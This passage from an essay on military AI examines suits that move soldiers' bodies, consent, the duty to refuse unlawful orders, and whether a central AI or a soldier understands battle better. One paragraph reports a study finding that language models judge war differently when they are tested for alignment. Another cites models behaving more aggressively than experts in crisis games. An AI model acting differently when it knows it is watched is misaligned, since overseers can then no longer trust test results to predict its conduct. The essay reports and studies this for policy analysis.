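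### Blame on the nearest person

Requiring an officer to approve every shot would do little to protect the farmer if the officer had only four seconds, a blurred image and a label reading "armed". He would be the last person to act before the farmer died, but would have little chance to prevent the death. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. The operator absorbs the blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the people who built it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

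Devitt holds that a person is morally to blame only if they know the situation, are able to intervene and are free to decide. The officer at the screen barely meets the first two conditions, and if his superiors expect him to follow the software, he may not meet the third. She calls such people "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whose army has put them where they cannot decide well, in contrast to the bad apples who kill civilians deliberately. Some cooked apples may become detached from their work, and others may suffer moral injury, a lasting distress at having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

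White likewise warned that blaming whoever is closest to a crime would place too much responsibility on operators. He pointed to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave several cancer patients fatal doses. Operators had overridden its protective shutdowns, but its software also had errors, which investigators who looked only at the operators would have missed.

The responsibility argument therefore supports requiring a human decision only if the person is able to make it. If an officer had to approve a use of force without the time or information to judge it, the responsibility gap would be harder to see, because the officer's name would be on the record. Supporters generally accept this condition. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks, the campaign Stop Killer Robots maintained that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human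 control over weapons.

### What changes when a human body carries the weapon

The farmer's death raises the same questions about legal judgement whether the gun was on a robot or an unconscious soldier. In both cases, the same commander switched on the software, and it made the same mistake about the spade. The soldier's presence does not make the decision to fire a human one, even if the suit uses her finger to pull the trigger.

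The incapacitated soldier's body does affect what other people believe they are facing. Human Rights Watch worries that a person confronted by an armed machine may not know how to behave, and that the machine may misread his fear as a threat. Someone facing the suit would instead see a soldier, and might shout that he was a farmer, or hold up a child, hoping she would take pity on him. She could not hear him, and he might lose the seconds he needed to take cover.

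The argument from restraint also becomes stronger if an army can take over soldiers who are awake, because they might have refused to fire, whereas a robot has no conscience to override. A suit that can shoot for an unconscious wearer could, with different settings, shoot for one who had just said no. An officer who wanted to fire on a crowd would then not need his soldiers' consent, and it would look to onlookers as if they had agreed to obey him.

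People are also likely to blame her. No witness would accuse a robot of murder, but the farmer's family may have seen a soldier shoot him. She may blame herself too. In the tapping experiments, some volunteers felt that they had made movements that a machine had started, and a soldier who woke with a concussion and a warm rifle in her hands could easily conclude that she had fired it. Although she did nothing herself, she might feel something like what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "agent-regret", which a lorry driver feels when he kills a child through no fault of his own.

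The suit's log could show when the soldier lost consciousness and which commands moved the gun. But her army would hold that log, and it might prefer to blame human error than to find a defect that a thousand other suits share. If the enemy captured her, its prosecutors might never see the log. An army that armed such suits would therefore owe their wearers a copy of the log, stored where neither the manufacturer nor the commander could alter it.

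## The case for the soldier's authority over body and conscience

Suppose the suit's gun had hit an enemy fighter instead of a farmer, and an officer had approved the shot. When the soldier woke up, she could still object that nobody had the right to fight with her body. Neither better targeting software nor having a human approve every shot would answer her objection, because both protect the people in front of the gun rather than the soldier wearing the suit.

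### Bodily and mental integrity

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN human rights treaties, forbids torture and degrading treatment and, in the same article, medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. The European Court of Human Rights treats a person's physical and psychological integrity as part of the right to private life. *Doctors Playing Gods?* (Moulin, 2021), a legal study of experiments with brain–machine interfaces, cites cases in which the court found violations of this right because doctors had treated children despite their parents' objections.

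Soldiers keep these rights, but armies can limit them. An army decides where a soldier lives, when she sleeps and whether she may speak to a newspaper. In *Brain-computer interfaces could allow soldiers to control weapons with their thoughts* (2022), the philosopher Nancy Jecker and the neurosurgeon Andrew Ko point out that the US military already restricts soldiers' speech and religious practice in ways that civilians do not face, and ask whether infringing soldiers' rights over their own minds would be any different.

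A soldier can disobey an ordinary restriction and face a court martial, but bodily control works whatever she decides. A critic could reply that armies already use physical force on their own members, since military police may drag a soldier to a cell. But dragging someone is different from acting with her body. A guard who grips a prisoner's hand and signs a confession with it does something worse than dragging him to the desk, although it takes less force. Walking a limp soldier to cover is more like dragging her, while closing her finger on a trigger is more like signing the confession.

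Jecker and Ko base their own view on human capabilities, meaning what a person must be able to do and be to live with dignity, such as moving freely and staying healthy. They argue that a BCI must leave its user at least a minimum of every central capability. If it enhances her beyond normal human limits, it must serve her own goals and not only other people's. In their view, a device that controls her movements infringes her dignity unless she has some ability to override it. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, goes further and calls for an "unconditional possibility" of overriding the device whenever the user thinks it necessary.

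Both tests rule out a suit that moves an alert soldier against her will. They are harder to apply to an unconscious soldier, who cannot override anything. Read literally, they would forbid the suit to walk her out of the line of fire, which would protect her dignity but leave her to die. A more sensible rule would require the override to work whenever she can use it, and would let her turn off the rescue function before the patrol.

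A device could also act on a soldier's mind rather than her limbs. A closed-loop interface records brain activity, uses AI to detect a state such as anxiety or overload, and stimulates the brain to correct it. In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, the security scholar Kamienski examines how this would affect a soldier's autonomy. On the traditional view, people are autonomous if they act intentionally, understand what they are doing and are free from undue control. Kamienski doubts that the device could implant a goal, but it could, without the soldier knowing, narrow the options she considers.

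A second view of autonomy emphasises the sense of agency. Some patients with electrodes deep in their brains have reported feeling like an "electric doll", and Kamienski thinks soldiers could experience something similar. On a third view, autonomy depends on a person's relations with others. These would now include relations with machines, which would make it harder to say whose decision an action expressed. The evidence from patients is suggestive, but they were being treated for an illness, and armies have barely used such devices outside the laboratory.

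### The duty to refuse

Every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, according to the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law. The ICRC derives this duty from the rule that soldiers who commit a war crime on such an order cannot use the order as a defence. The Nuremberg tribunal had already rejected superior orders as a defence. Under the Rome Statute, every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity is manifestly unlawful.

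The word "manifestly" sets a high standard. In 1956 Israeli border police had orders to shoot anyone who broke a curfew. At Kafr Qasim they killed nearly 50 villagers who were coming home from work and had not heard about the curfew. The court that convicted several of the policemen said a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it as a warning. Some officers in other villages had the same order but let people go home.

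This duty covers much less than a soldier's conscience might. If she thinks a lawful attack is cruel, she must generally still take part. UN human rights bodies derive a right to refuse military service from freedom of conscience, but few armies let a serving soldier choose among wars, let alone among orders. People who put her conscience first therefore ask for more than the law gives her. A commander could object that no army can fight if every soldier can refuse orders. Those who put her conscience first can answer that the army could still punish her for refusing, and would lose only the use of her body.

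A machine that controls a soldier's body removes her chance to refuse, because it can move her whether or not she obeys. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), a conference report from the UN's disarmament research institute, raises a related problem. If commanders could alter a soldier's hormones or brain activity from a distance, it would be unclear how to judge her duty to disobey when the impulse to act came from outside. The report also warns that in some designs the soldier would become a "human interface" through which a system carries out what someone has programmed it to do.

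The duty to refuse exists partly to protect victims, and bodily control could remove that protection even if the soldier herself breaks no duty. A defender of bodily control could say that she has not obeyed anything if a machine moved her finger, and that would help her in court. The villagers near Kafr Qasim got home because some of the officers between the order and the shooting would not carry it out. Suits that controlled those officers and their men could have carried out the order in every village.

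An AI that only gives orders leaves a soldier able to refuse, but it could make refusal less likely. She has a duty to disobey an order only if its illegality is apparent, and a central AI might send her coordinates without telling her that they belong to a school. Human commanders can hide a target's identity too, but she can ask an officer why he wants it hit and notice if he hesitates. Software could also divide an attack into such small tasks that the soldier who loads, the one who aims and the one who fires all see nothing wrong with their own part.

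Automation bias could also discourage refusal. Kamienski cites research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80% of the time. Those participants were not deciding whether to kill anyone, and soldiers might examine an order to shoot more carefully, so the figure may not apply to them. The same equipment could also make refusal easier, since a headset that marked the building as a school would give the soldier grounds to disobey. Much therefore depends on whether the army lets her see the information behind an order.

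Devices that act on the mind are a more subtle threat. Jecker and Ko describe implants that would suppress a soldier's fear and anxiety. An implant that also dulled her revulsion could leave her free to refuse an order to shoot prisoners but less likely to feel that she should. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, add that a machine's inputs may be subconscious, so that the user can no longer tell them from her own thoughts. She would then find it hard to know whether she was following her conscience.

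### Whether a soldier can freely agree

If a soldier agrees to let a suit move her body, much of the objection from bodily integrity disappears. Researchers who study enhanced soldiers therefore spend a lot of time asking whether her consent would be valid.

In *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022) argue that military science has historically neglected the ethics of testing such devices. They list threats to soldiers' health and cognitive liberty (freedom from interference with their own minds), and expect some soldiers to have trouble readjusting to civilian life. They want researchers to consider soldiers' special status as experimental subjects but also to weigh military necessity, so their position is more permissive than the view that a soldier's authority over her body always comes first.

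*Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface* (2018) says that soldiers face pressure from the chain of command and may also feel bound to accept anything that could help them and their teammates survive. Wanting to survive does not make consent unfree, since patients can freely consent to surgery for the same reason. Rank is a more serious problem because the person asking for consent may also control the soldier's promotion. UNIDIR adds that recruits from disadvantaged backgrounds may face coercion or incentives that are hard to turn down.

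The US Air Force's use of amphetamines on long missions shows how a voluntary choice can come under pressure. Pilots signed a form stating that taking the pills was voluntary, but it also warned that a commander could judge a pilot who declined them unfit for the mission. A unit could likewise exclude a soldier from patrols for turning down a rescue suit.

The law protects soldiers best while a device is still experimental. Moulin concludes that human rights law permits experiments only with free consent and a reasonable balance of risk and benefit. He also concludes that military hierarchy makes it necessary to work out how armies can meet these conditions. He cites a US statute that generally bars the Pentagon from paying for experiments on people who have not given informed consent in advance. Under the Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors, a subject must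 also be free to end an experiment she can no longer bear.

These protections mostly lapse once a device becomes standard equipment. Soldiers do not sign consent forms for their helmets, for example. An army could therefore follow every rule while testing a suit on volunteers, then order everyone else to wear it.

Experts at a 2023 conference at the University of Pennsylvania disagreed about whether medical ethics was the right model for enhancing soldiers, according to *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers*, an account of the conference by Brown, a US Army officer. Some preferred to compare enhanced soldiers with test pilots, who knowingly accept extreme risks. Others thought informed consent to some enhancements was a "pipe dream" because nobody can know beforehand what life will be like afterwards. The comparison with test pilots only partly fits the rescue suit, because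 a pilot can usually abandon a test that goes wrong and an unconscious soldier cannot.

Consent is easier to defend for a suit than for an implant, because a soldier can take the suit off at the end of the day. The experts Brown describes favoured reversible enhancements over irreversible ones that were equally harmful. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025) warns that lifelong changes make it harder for soldiers to give meaningful consent.

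The suit is also easier to understand than a closed-loop interface. Kamienski argues that a soldier can agree to use such an interface even if she can't grasp how it influences her from moment to moment. She could watch a rescue suit do its one task on a training ground, but some dangers would be harder to see. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that attackers could feed false signals into a BCI and cause unwanted movements, and a suit with a radio link might have similar weaknesses. Her army would have to tell her about such dangers, because agreeing to let it move her doesn't mean agreeing to let an enemy do so.

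### Consent given in advance

Hospitals rely on advance consent when a patient agrees to an operation that the surgeon will perform while she is unconscious. But the patient knows which operation she will have and roughly when, while the soldier does not know where or how badly she will be wounded. Her consent to "whatever the central AI thinks best" would therefore give the AI almost unlimited power over her. Consent to a specific act, such as walking her to the nearest cover, would be much closer to the patient's consent.

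She must also be able to change her mind. She can withdraw her consent until she passes out, if the suit has a switch within reach. She cannot withdraw it while unconscious, so her last decision has to stand, as it does in surgery. When she wakes, her permission should end as soon as she resists.

A soldier who expected to panic after a blast might ask for the opposite, telling the suit beforehand to ignore her struggling until it reached cover. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements for a future crisis. On a battlefield such an arrangement is risky, because the suit might not be able to tell whether she was struggling out of panic or for a good reason, such as having seen a mine that the suit hadn't detected.

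Jecker and Ko imagine an AI that predicts which option a soldier would choose and directly controls her behaviour accordingly. Relatives do something similar when doctors ask them what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Such a prediction might justify rescuing an unconscious soldier who had never said whether she wanted to be rescued. It cannot replace the choice of a soldier who is awake, because even an accurate prediction that she would agree gives her no chance to refuse.

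A soldier also cannot use advance consent to give up her duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, because that duty protects other people. Agreeing to let the army walk her to cover would not affect this duty. But if she agreed to let it fight with her body, she would have no way to refuse an unlawful attack. A promise to attack only lawful targets would not solve this, because she could do nothing if the army broke it.

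### Vaccines, drugs and mortal risk

Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, may find this emphasis on consent strange. Armies already order soldiers to get vaccinated, supply them with stimulants and send them to places where they will probably die. At the Pennsylvania conference, many participants asked why consent should matter so much when soldiers regularly face danger without it. Brown argues that the need for consent must rest on more than risk.

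The cost of respecting consent could be small. Suppose that rescue suits would save ten lives a year in a force where everyone wore one, and that a tenth of soldiers refused them. If these soldiers faced the same dangers as the rest, letting them refuse would cost

10 × 0.1 = 1

life a year. These numbers are invented. The person who died would usually be someone who had turned the suit down, which is a reason to respect her choice. But her comrades might also die trying to carry her. This is the best argument for compulsion, and it makes the suit resemble a vaccine, since an unvaccinated soldier can infect her barracks.

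A vaccine, however, leaves the soldier in control of her limbs. She can also refuse it and accept the consequences. The Pentagon discharged more than 8,000 service members who refused the COVID-19 vaccine after it became compulsory in 2021, but it did not inject them by force. The law also limits compulsion. In 2003 a US federal judge halted compulsory anthrax vaccination because regulators had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax, and under US law only the president can waive soldiers' consent to an unapproved drug. An army that compared its suit to a vaccine would therefore first have to prove that the suit worked.

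Jecker and Ko report that utilitarian defenders of brain enhancement compare it to caffeine, which also speeds up thinking. Kamienski replies that people can usually feel what caffeine or a stimulant drug does to them, whereas a closed-loop interface works below awareness. A tired soldier who has taken a pill can allow for its effects when she judges whether to shoot, but she can't allow for a device's effects if she doesn't know what it has changed.

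An army's right to ask a soldier to risk her life does not give it the right to operate her body. The comparison with mortal risk is the hardest to answer, because dying is worse than being walked 300 metres. But a soldier ordered to hold a bridge stays there by her own effort, and she can still surrender or run. Similarly, a fire service may send people into burning buildings, but it may not drug them so that they cannot turn back.

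The comparison with vaccination is strongest for a proven suit that only rescues people. An army might reasonably require soldiers to carry one, but it would have less reason to forbid them from switching off its takeover function. The comparison fails for combat, since neither a vaccine nor a stimulant fires a weapon. Experts drew a similar distinction in a 2025 survey, *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, which found that the more they regarded a technology as an enhancement, the less ethically acceptable they considered it. They were most comfortable with treatments that restore health, and a device that gets a casualty to a medic is closer to such treatment than one that keeps her fighting.

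### What UNESCO's standard covers

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It is the first global standard in the field, but UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that governments can base their own policies on.

Many provisions of UNESCO's framework on neurotechnology ethics would help a soldier who objected to machine control. It rejects open and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology. Employers may introduce such devices only if workers opt in with free and informed consent and can opt out at any time. States should ensure that nobody uses the technology to force people to conform. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* adds that states should prohibit even indirect pressure on people to accept enhancement.

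An army that applied the workplace rules to soldiers could not order them to wear a brain device. Governments could easily argue that these rules were not written for armed forces. UNIDIR finds that international efforts to govern neurotechnology, including the Recommendation, have not yet considered military uses. The Canada, Germany and UK National Commissions for UNESCO (2026) do mention military use, but only as one of the risks of misuse.

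The UN Human Rights Council has instead asked how existing human rights law applies to neurotechnology. *Guiding principles for states on human rights* reports that the council requested draft guidelines from its advisory committee in April 2025. UNIDIR suggests that this work could be a basis for military rules, because concerns about autonomy and mental privacy may be more urgent in an army than outside it.

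The rescue suit also exposes a gap in UNESCO's definition of neurotechnology. The standard covers devices that interact with the nervous system, and data from which someone could infer a mental state. If the suit used the soldier's heart rate to judge whether she was conscious, the standard would cover that data. Electrodes that stimulated her nerves to make her muscles contract would probably count as neurotechnology. But motors that moved her legs from outside might not, even if they walked her somewhere she had refused to go.

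## Whether the soldier or the central AI understands the situation better

A soldier who refuses an AI's order may save a civilian whom the software mistook for a fighter, or she may walk into an ambush that a drone has already filmed. Supporters of AI command expect the ambush more often, because a central AI has more sensors than she does, while supporters of human control expect software to misjudge people. Both can be right, because understanding a battlefield takes several abilities, and a soldier may be better than the AI at some and worse at others.

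Psychologists call the combination situational awareness. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into three levels. The first is perceiving what is nearby, such as a man in a doorway holding something long. The second is understanding what it means, for example that he is a farmer with a spade sheltering from the gunfire. The third is predicting what will happen next, perhaps that he will run across the road to his children. A mistake at one level usually carries over to the next, so a soldier who takes the spade for a rifle will also expect the man to shoot.

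Endsley was describing human minds. The practical equivalent for software is detecting the man, classifying him correctly and predicting his movements. Software could do all this without experiencing the scene, so doing it well would not refute the objection that a machine cannot grasp what a death is.

### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

The central AI's biggest advantage is perception, since it can monitor a drone's view and the patrol's four headsets at once for hours. A soldier behind a wall sees a small part of the field, and under fire she may look only at where the shots are coming from.

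But she also has information that no sensor sends to the centre. She can feel that a car's bonnet is still warm, smell cooking in a house marked empty on the map, or hear that the voice behind a door belongs to a child. Engineers could add sensors for some of this, although each would need power and radio bandwidth.

At the second level, software benefits from memory. It can compare a vehicle with thousands of stored images and check every target against a list of protected buildings. People make mistakes in such checks. In 2015 US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues attribute the mistake to inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to identify the target before the strike. A computer with the hospital's coordinates could have raised an alarm, provided the crew's own coordinates were right.

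Intent is harder to store in a list. A man who wants to surrender may raise only one hand because his other arm is broken, or shout from a cellar where no camera can see him. A soldier nearby could understand him from his voice and movements. She might also suspect an ambush because a market is unusually quiet, but only if she had been there often enough to know what was usual. A central AI with months of drone footage might detect the change sooner than a soldier who arrived yesterday.

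Software is good at predicting where a shell will land, when a vehicle will run out of fuel or which two units will meet at a crossing. Predicting what a frightened person will do is a different task, and a soldier can draw on her own experience of fear to do it. Neither the software nor the soldier can easily predict an enemy who is trying to be unpredictable.

An unconscious soldier has no awareness at any of the three levels, so in an incapacity takeover the comparison is between the central AI and the people who can still see her, such as her comrades or an officer watching her headset feed.

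### AI against fighter pilots

Air combat has produced the most direct contests between AI and people. In August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat seven other AI teams at the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. It then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which hosted the final.

The simulation removed most of the problem of perception. C4ISRNET reported that the AI had perfect information, which never happens in the field, while the pilot used a fake stick in a virtual seat. The software also took shots that pilots would never take in training. According to The Washington Times (2024), its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Five fights against one pilot are a very small sample. An AI that won only 55% of its fights would win five in a row about 5% of the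 time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Heron's victories are poor evidence that its software understood the fight better than the pilot did. During the competition, the software often turned towards where it predicted the other aircraft would go, which a DARPA commentator who was himself a fighter pilot considered a basic error. In Endsley's terms, it was weak at foreseeing what would happen next, but it recovered because it aimed so well.

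DARPA and the Air Force then moved the contest to a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. They flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, with pilots aboard who could take over, but did not disclose whether the human or the AI had won the dogfights. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft in May 2024 and saw 10 or 12 set-ups against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024), he described the result as "roughly an even fight" and thought the AI would have beaten a less experienced pilot. Kendall ran the service developing the technology, and he gave an impression rather than a score. Still, by his account, the AI was only about even with the pilot in the air, after clearly leading in the simulator.

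Later trials made the AI's task more realistic. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) explains that the AI used data from the jet's own sensors, manoeuvred the jet and signalled to the pilot when to fire a simulated missile. Saab said it had also changed the mission and withheld essential data, according to GovConExec. On the third flight, the AI faced a Gripen D flown by a human pilot. Reuters' *Saab and Helsing pit AI-piloted warplane against real fighter pilot* (2025) called the trial inconclusive on whether the AI or the Gripen D's pilot did better.

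In the summer of 2026, the X-62A followed a real jet using a real infrared sensor instead of simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 training aircraft, and getting into position behind a trainer is much easier than fighting an opponent who shoots back. An AI agent is also flying a standard F-16 in tests that DARPA (2026) announced in July, with a pilot who can take back control by flipping a switch. The programme's manager said hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the "extreme fog and friction of modern warfare".

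These trials show that software can fly a fighter about as well as a good pilot in some kinds of combat. They are weaker evidence about infantry combat, because a pilot over a test range has one opponent in an otherwise empty sky, while a soldier in a town may have dozens of people in view, most of whom she must not shoot.

### Machine plans and staff plans

A central AI would do more planning than dogfighting. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called DASH. Companies build the software in about two weeks, and military staff solve the same kinds of problem. The plans, called courses of action, specify which aircraft, weapons and support to use and in what order.

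In the second experiment, the staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, making the tools about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the machine plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as the staff and that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

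Generating plans quickly can make subtle errors harder to find. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, 90 would be faulty, and an officer who spent one minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find them all. A tool that offered only three plans, all of them good, would be more useful.

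The AI tools got their best result in the third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. In the Air Force's account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans met that standard.

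Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a navy ship that was adrift, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To keep the event open to six companies, the Air Force used unclassified data instead of the data the staff were used to. The computers retained everything in the roughly 20 pages of documents that both sides got, while the people forgot some of it. The company with the 97% score had also reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could process.

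The two percentages therefore compare the best of several tools, working from data that people had prepared for it, with a mixed group of people doing unfamiliar work. A fairer test would let an experienced staff use its normal systems. The gap is still too large to dismiss, because tired junior officers also face unfamiliar problems in real wars. The result is good evidence that software can outperform such officers when the facts are already written down.

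Establishing the facts is a separate task from writing courses of action. The briefing gave the AI the likelihood that each missile would defeat each target, but on a battlefield someone has to work out what the target is. People also had to add the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully represent it. The examples in the published accounts involve aircraft, ships and electronic signals, and none requires anyone to decide whether a person is a civilian. Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan.

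A two-week trial in May 2026 covered more of the process. Software from different companies identified possible targets, matched weapons to them and then generated plans. An air battle manager said his team had gone from one task an hour to five or six, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and that early trends again showed a large gain in speed. Linking the three tools also affects how sound the plans are, because if the first tool misidentifies an object, the second will match a weapon to it and the third will generate a plan for it. A later exercise, described in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and measured the crew's workload. Those measurements are useful for designing software but do not show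 who plans better.

### Language models in war games

A central AI that had to interpret reports and explain its orders would probably include a large language model. Researchers have tested how such models judge an opponent by having them play leaders or commanders in written scenarios.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which tested leading models in simulated nuclear crises, describes a 2024 study that compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices. They also failed to take proper account of differences between opponents. An AI commander with that weakness would treat a cautious enemy and a reckless one alike, and so would misunderstand the situation even if all its information were correct.

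Those models are now several generations old, but differences between models have persisted. In a 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games where each player could cooperate or cheat. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models cooperated even with opponents who took advantage of them. Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. *AI Arms and Influence* found striking parallels to these results in the nuclear crises, although it used newer models. An army's choice of supplier could therefore change how its central AI reacts to an ambiguous enemy move, without any officer deciding that it should.

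Cheaper models can do much worse. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested low-cost models on a new strategy game, which they could not have memorised. Small models in its "legal-only" condition lost to an opponent that moved at random. Of two stronger systems, one lost all 50 games to a simple program that followed fixed rules. The other won 40% of its games against the same program and lost 54%, but 50 games are too few to show which was stronger. These results don't show how the best available models would perform, but they are relevant to a soldier's suit, which might have to run a small model on its own battery when it lost contact with the centre.

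Test scores may also mislead. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports in its title that testing changes models' judgment. If military software behaved the same way, its test results would be a poor guide to its conduct in combat. War games on paper also describe the situation in words, so they do not test whether the model can find the farmer in a blurred image before deciding what to do about him.

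### What delay does to the central AI's view

Even a perfect analysis may arrive too late. A headset has to capture an image, compress it and send it, and the central AI then has to process it and send back an instruction. During that time, people move. If the total delay is *τ* and a person runs at speed *v*, the distance between where the camera saw him and where he is when the instruction arrives is

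*d* = *vτ*.

With a delay of 0.6 seconds and a person running at 5 metres a second,

*d* = 5 × 0.6 = 3 metres.

A doorway is about one metre wide, so a shot at the old position would miss him and might hit whoever was now standing there. If the central AI sends an order to a soldier instead of moving a gun directly, her reaction time adds to the delay. People need roughly a quarter of a second to respond to a simple signal, which would increase the distance he moves to 4.25 metres. A soldier watching the man directly is delayed only by her own reaction time, during which he moves 1.25 metres.

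The central AI can correct for some of this by predicting his path. If he keeps running in a straight line at the same speed, the prediction will be exact. If he starts to brake or turn with an acceleration *a* just after the camera sees him, the error is

½*aτ*².

At an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 0.9 metres, less than a third of the uncorrected distance. So a delay of 0.6 seconds may be tolerable for tracking someone.

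A 0.6-second delay is much less tolerable when deciding whether to shoot someone. In that time he could drop a rifle, raise his hands or pull a child in front of him, and no formula can predict that from his earlier speed. The delay matters less when sending him a medic or warning a squad about a vehicle two kilometres away, because the right decision rarely changes within a second.

### Jamming and false data

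A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the other side uses, so that receivers cannot pick out the signal. Radio signals weaken with distance, so jamming is harder to overcome for soldiers at the front, who may be closer to the enemy's jammers than to their own headquarters. The enemy could also locate a soldier by the transmissions from a headset that constantly streams video. She might have to switch it off to stay hidden, and the central AI would then stop receiving her video just as she approached the enemy.

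The war in Ukraine shows how armies respond to jamming. A pilot who steers a small drone by video may lose the picture in the last part of the flight, where jamming is often heaviest. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) describes how Ukraine answered massive Russian jamming with drones whose onboard AI let them operate effectively without human supervision. If software on the drone can follow the target by itself, breaking the radio link no longer stops the attack. Both armies have also used drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, which keeps a person in control and is immune to radio jamming. Such a cable can work for a drone's single flight, but a soldier trailing one through a town would soon snag it.

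Jamming has encouraged armies to build autonomy into individual weapons, which is different from putting one AI in charge of everyone. Jamming also weakens the main argument for giving a central AI authority, its broader view of the situation, because that view depends on a communications link. The software on a disconnected suit may have no better view than the soldier wearing it, and she still has her hearing, touch and judgement.

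Feldman and colleagues warn that a drone swarm may become less coordinated as it loses communication or individual drones, and that its members might attack each other or targets that nobody designated. They recommend that armies detect this decline and disengage the affected weapons. By the same reasoning, a soldier's suit should lose any control over weapons when its link becomes unreliable, even if its local software still works.

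False data can do more damage than missing data, because a soldier can tell when her display has gone blank but may not notice when it is wrong. An enemy could set up inflatable tanks, imitate satellite signals so that every position on the map shifts by 200 metres, or capture a headset and send images from it. A broken sensor can also produce false data. Checking one source against another helps, and a central AI with many sources is well placed to do it. But if ten drones use the same false satellite signal, their agreement is not evidence that they are right. A soldier who can check the map against a church she can see may be the only independent source.

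### One error in every unit

Suppose that an army has 100 squads and that each human squad leader badly misreads the battle on 2% of days, independently of the others. A central AI misreads it on only 1% of days, but when it does, all 100 squads act on the error. These numbers are invented. On an average day, the expected number of misdirected squads is

100 × 0.02 = 2

under human leaders and

100 × 0.01 = 1

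under the central AI.

The AI halves the average error rate. But the human leaders will almost never all be wrong on the same day, while the central AI will misdirect the whole army about once every 100 days. An army can usually recover from losing two squads but might not recover from losing a hundred. Real squad leaders are not fully independent, because they share training and intelligence reports, and an army could limit a central AI's errors by running several different systems. The calculation shows only that a lower average error rate is not enough to justify central control.

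An enemy would also look for ways to cause errors. Feldman and colleagues compare combat AI with war elephants, which could behave unpredictably when they met something new. In 266 BC the defenders of Megara covered pigs in tar, set them on fire and drove them among the besiegers' elephants, which panicked and fled. The besieging king afterwards kept pigs with his elephants so that the elephants would get used to them. Developers can similarly retrain software to handle a new tactic, but they usually do so only after the tactic has defeated it once.

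In the meantime, an army may have to stop using the equipment. Feldman and colleagues expect that if an enemy turned an autonomous weapon on its own operators, the army would have to withdraw every weapon of that type and examine it. If all the army's soldiers depended on one central AI for orders, withdrawing that AI would leave the whole force without a commander.

### Whose view should prevail

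The evidence supports dividing tasks between the soldier and the central AI. The AI's assessment should normally prevail on positions, quantities and times that sensors measure reliably. The AI should plan routes around known minefields, share the positions of friendly units and work out which robot can reach a casualty first. Soldiers do these tasks slowly because no individual has all the data. But a soldier should still be able to reject a route when she can see that a bridge on it has collapsed.

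The soldier's view should prevail on what a nearby person is doing or intends to do, including whether he is surrendering or wounded and whether the object in his hands is a tool. The trials in aircraft and planning rooms provide no evidence that a central AI would judge these matters better, and delay puts it at a further disadvantage. The soldier's view should also prevail whenever the link is down or its data conflict with what she can plainly see.

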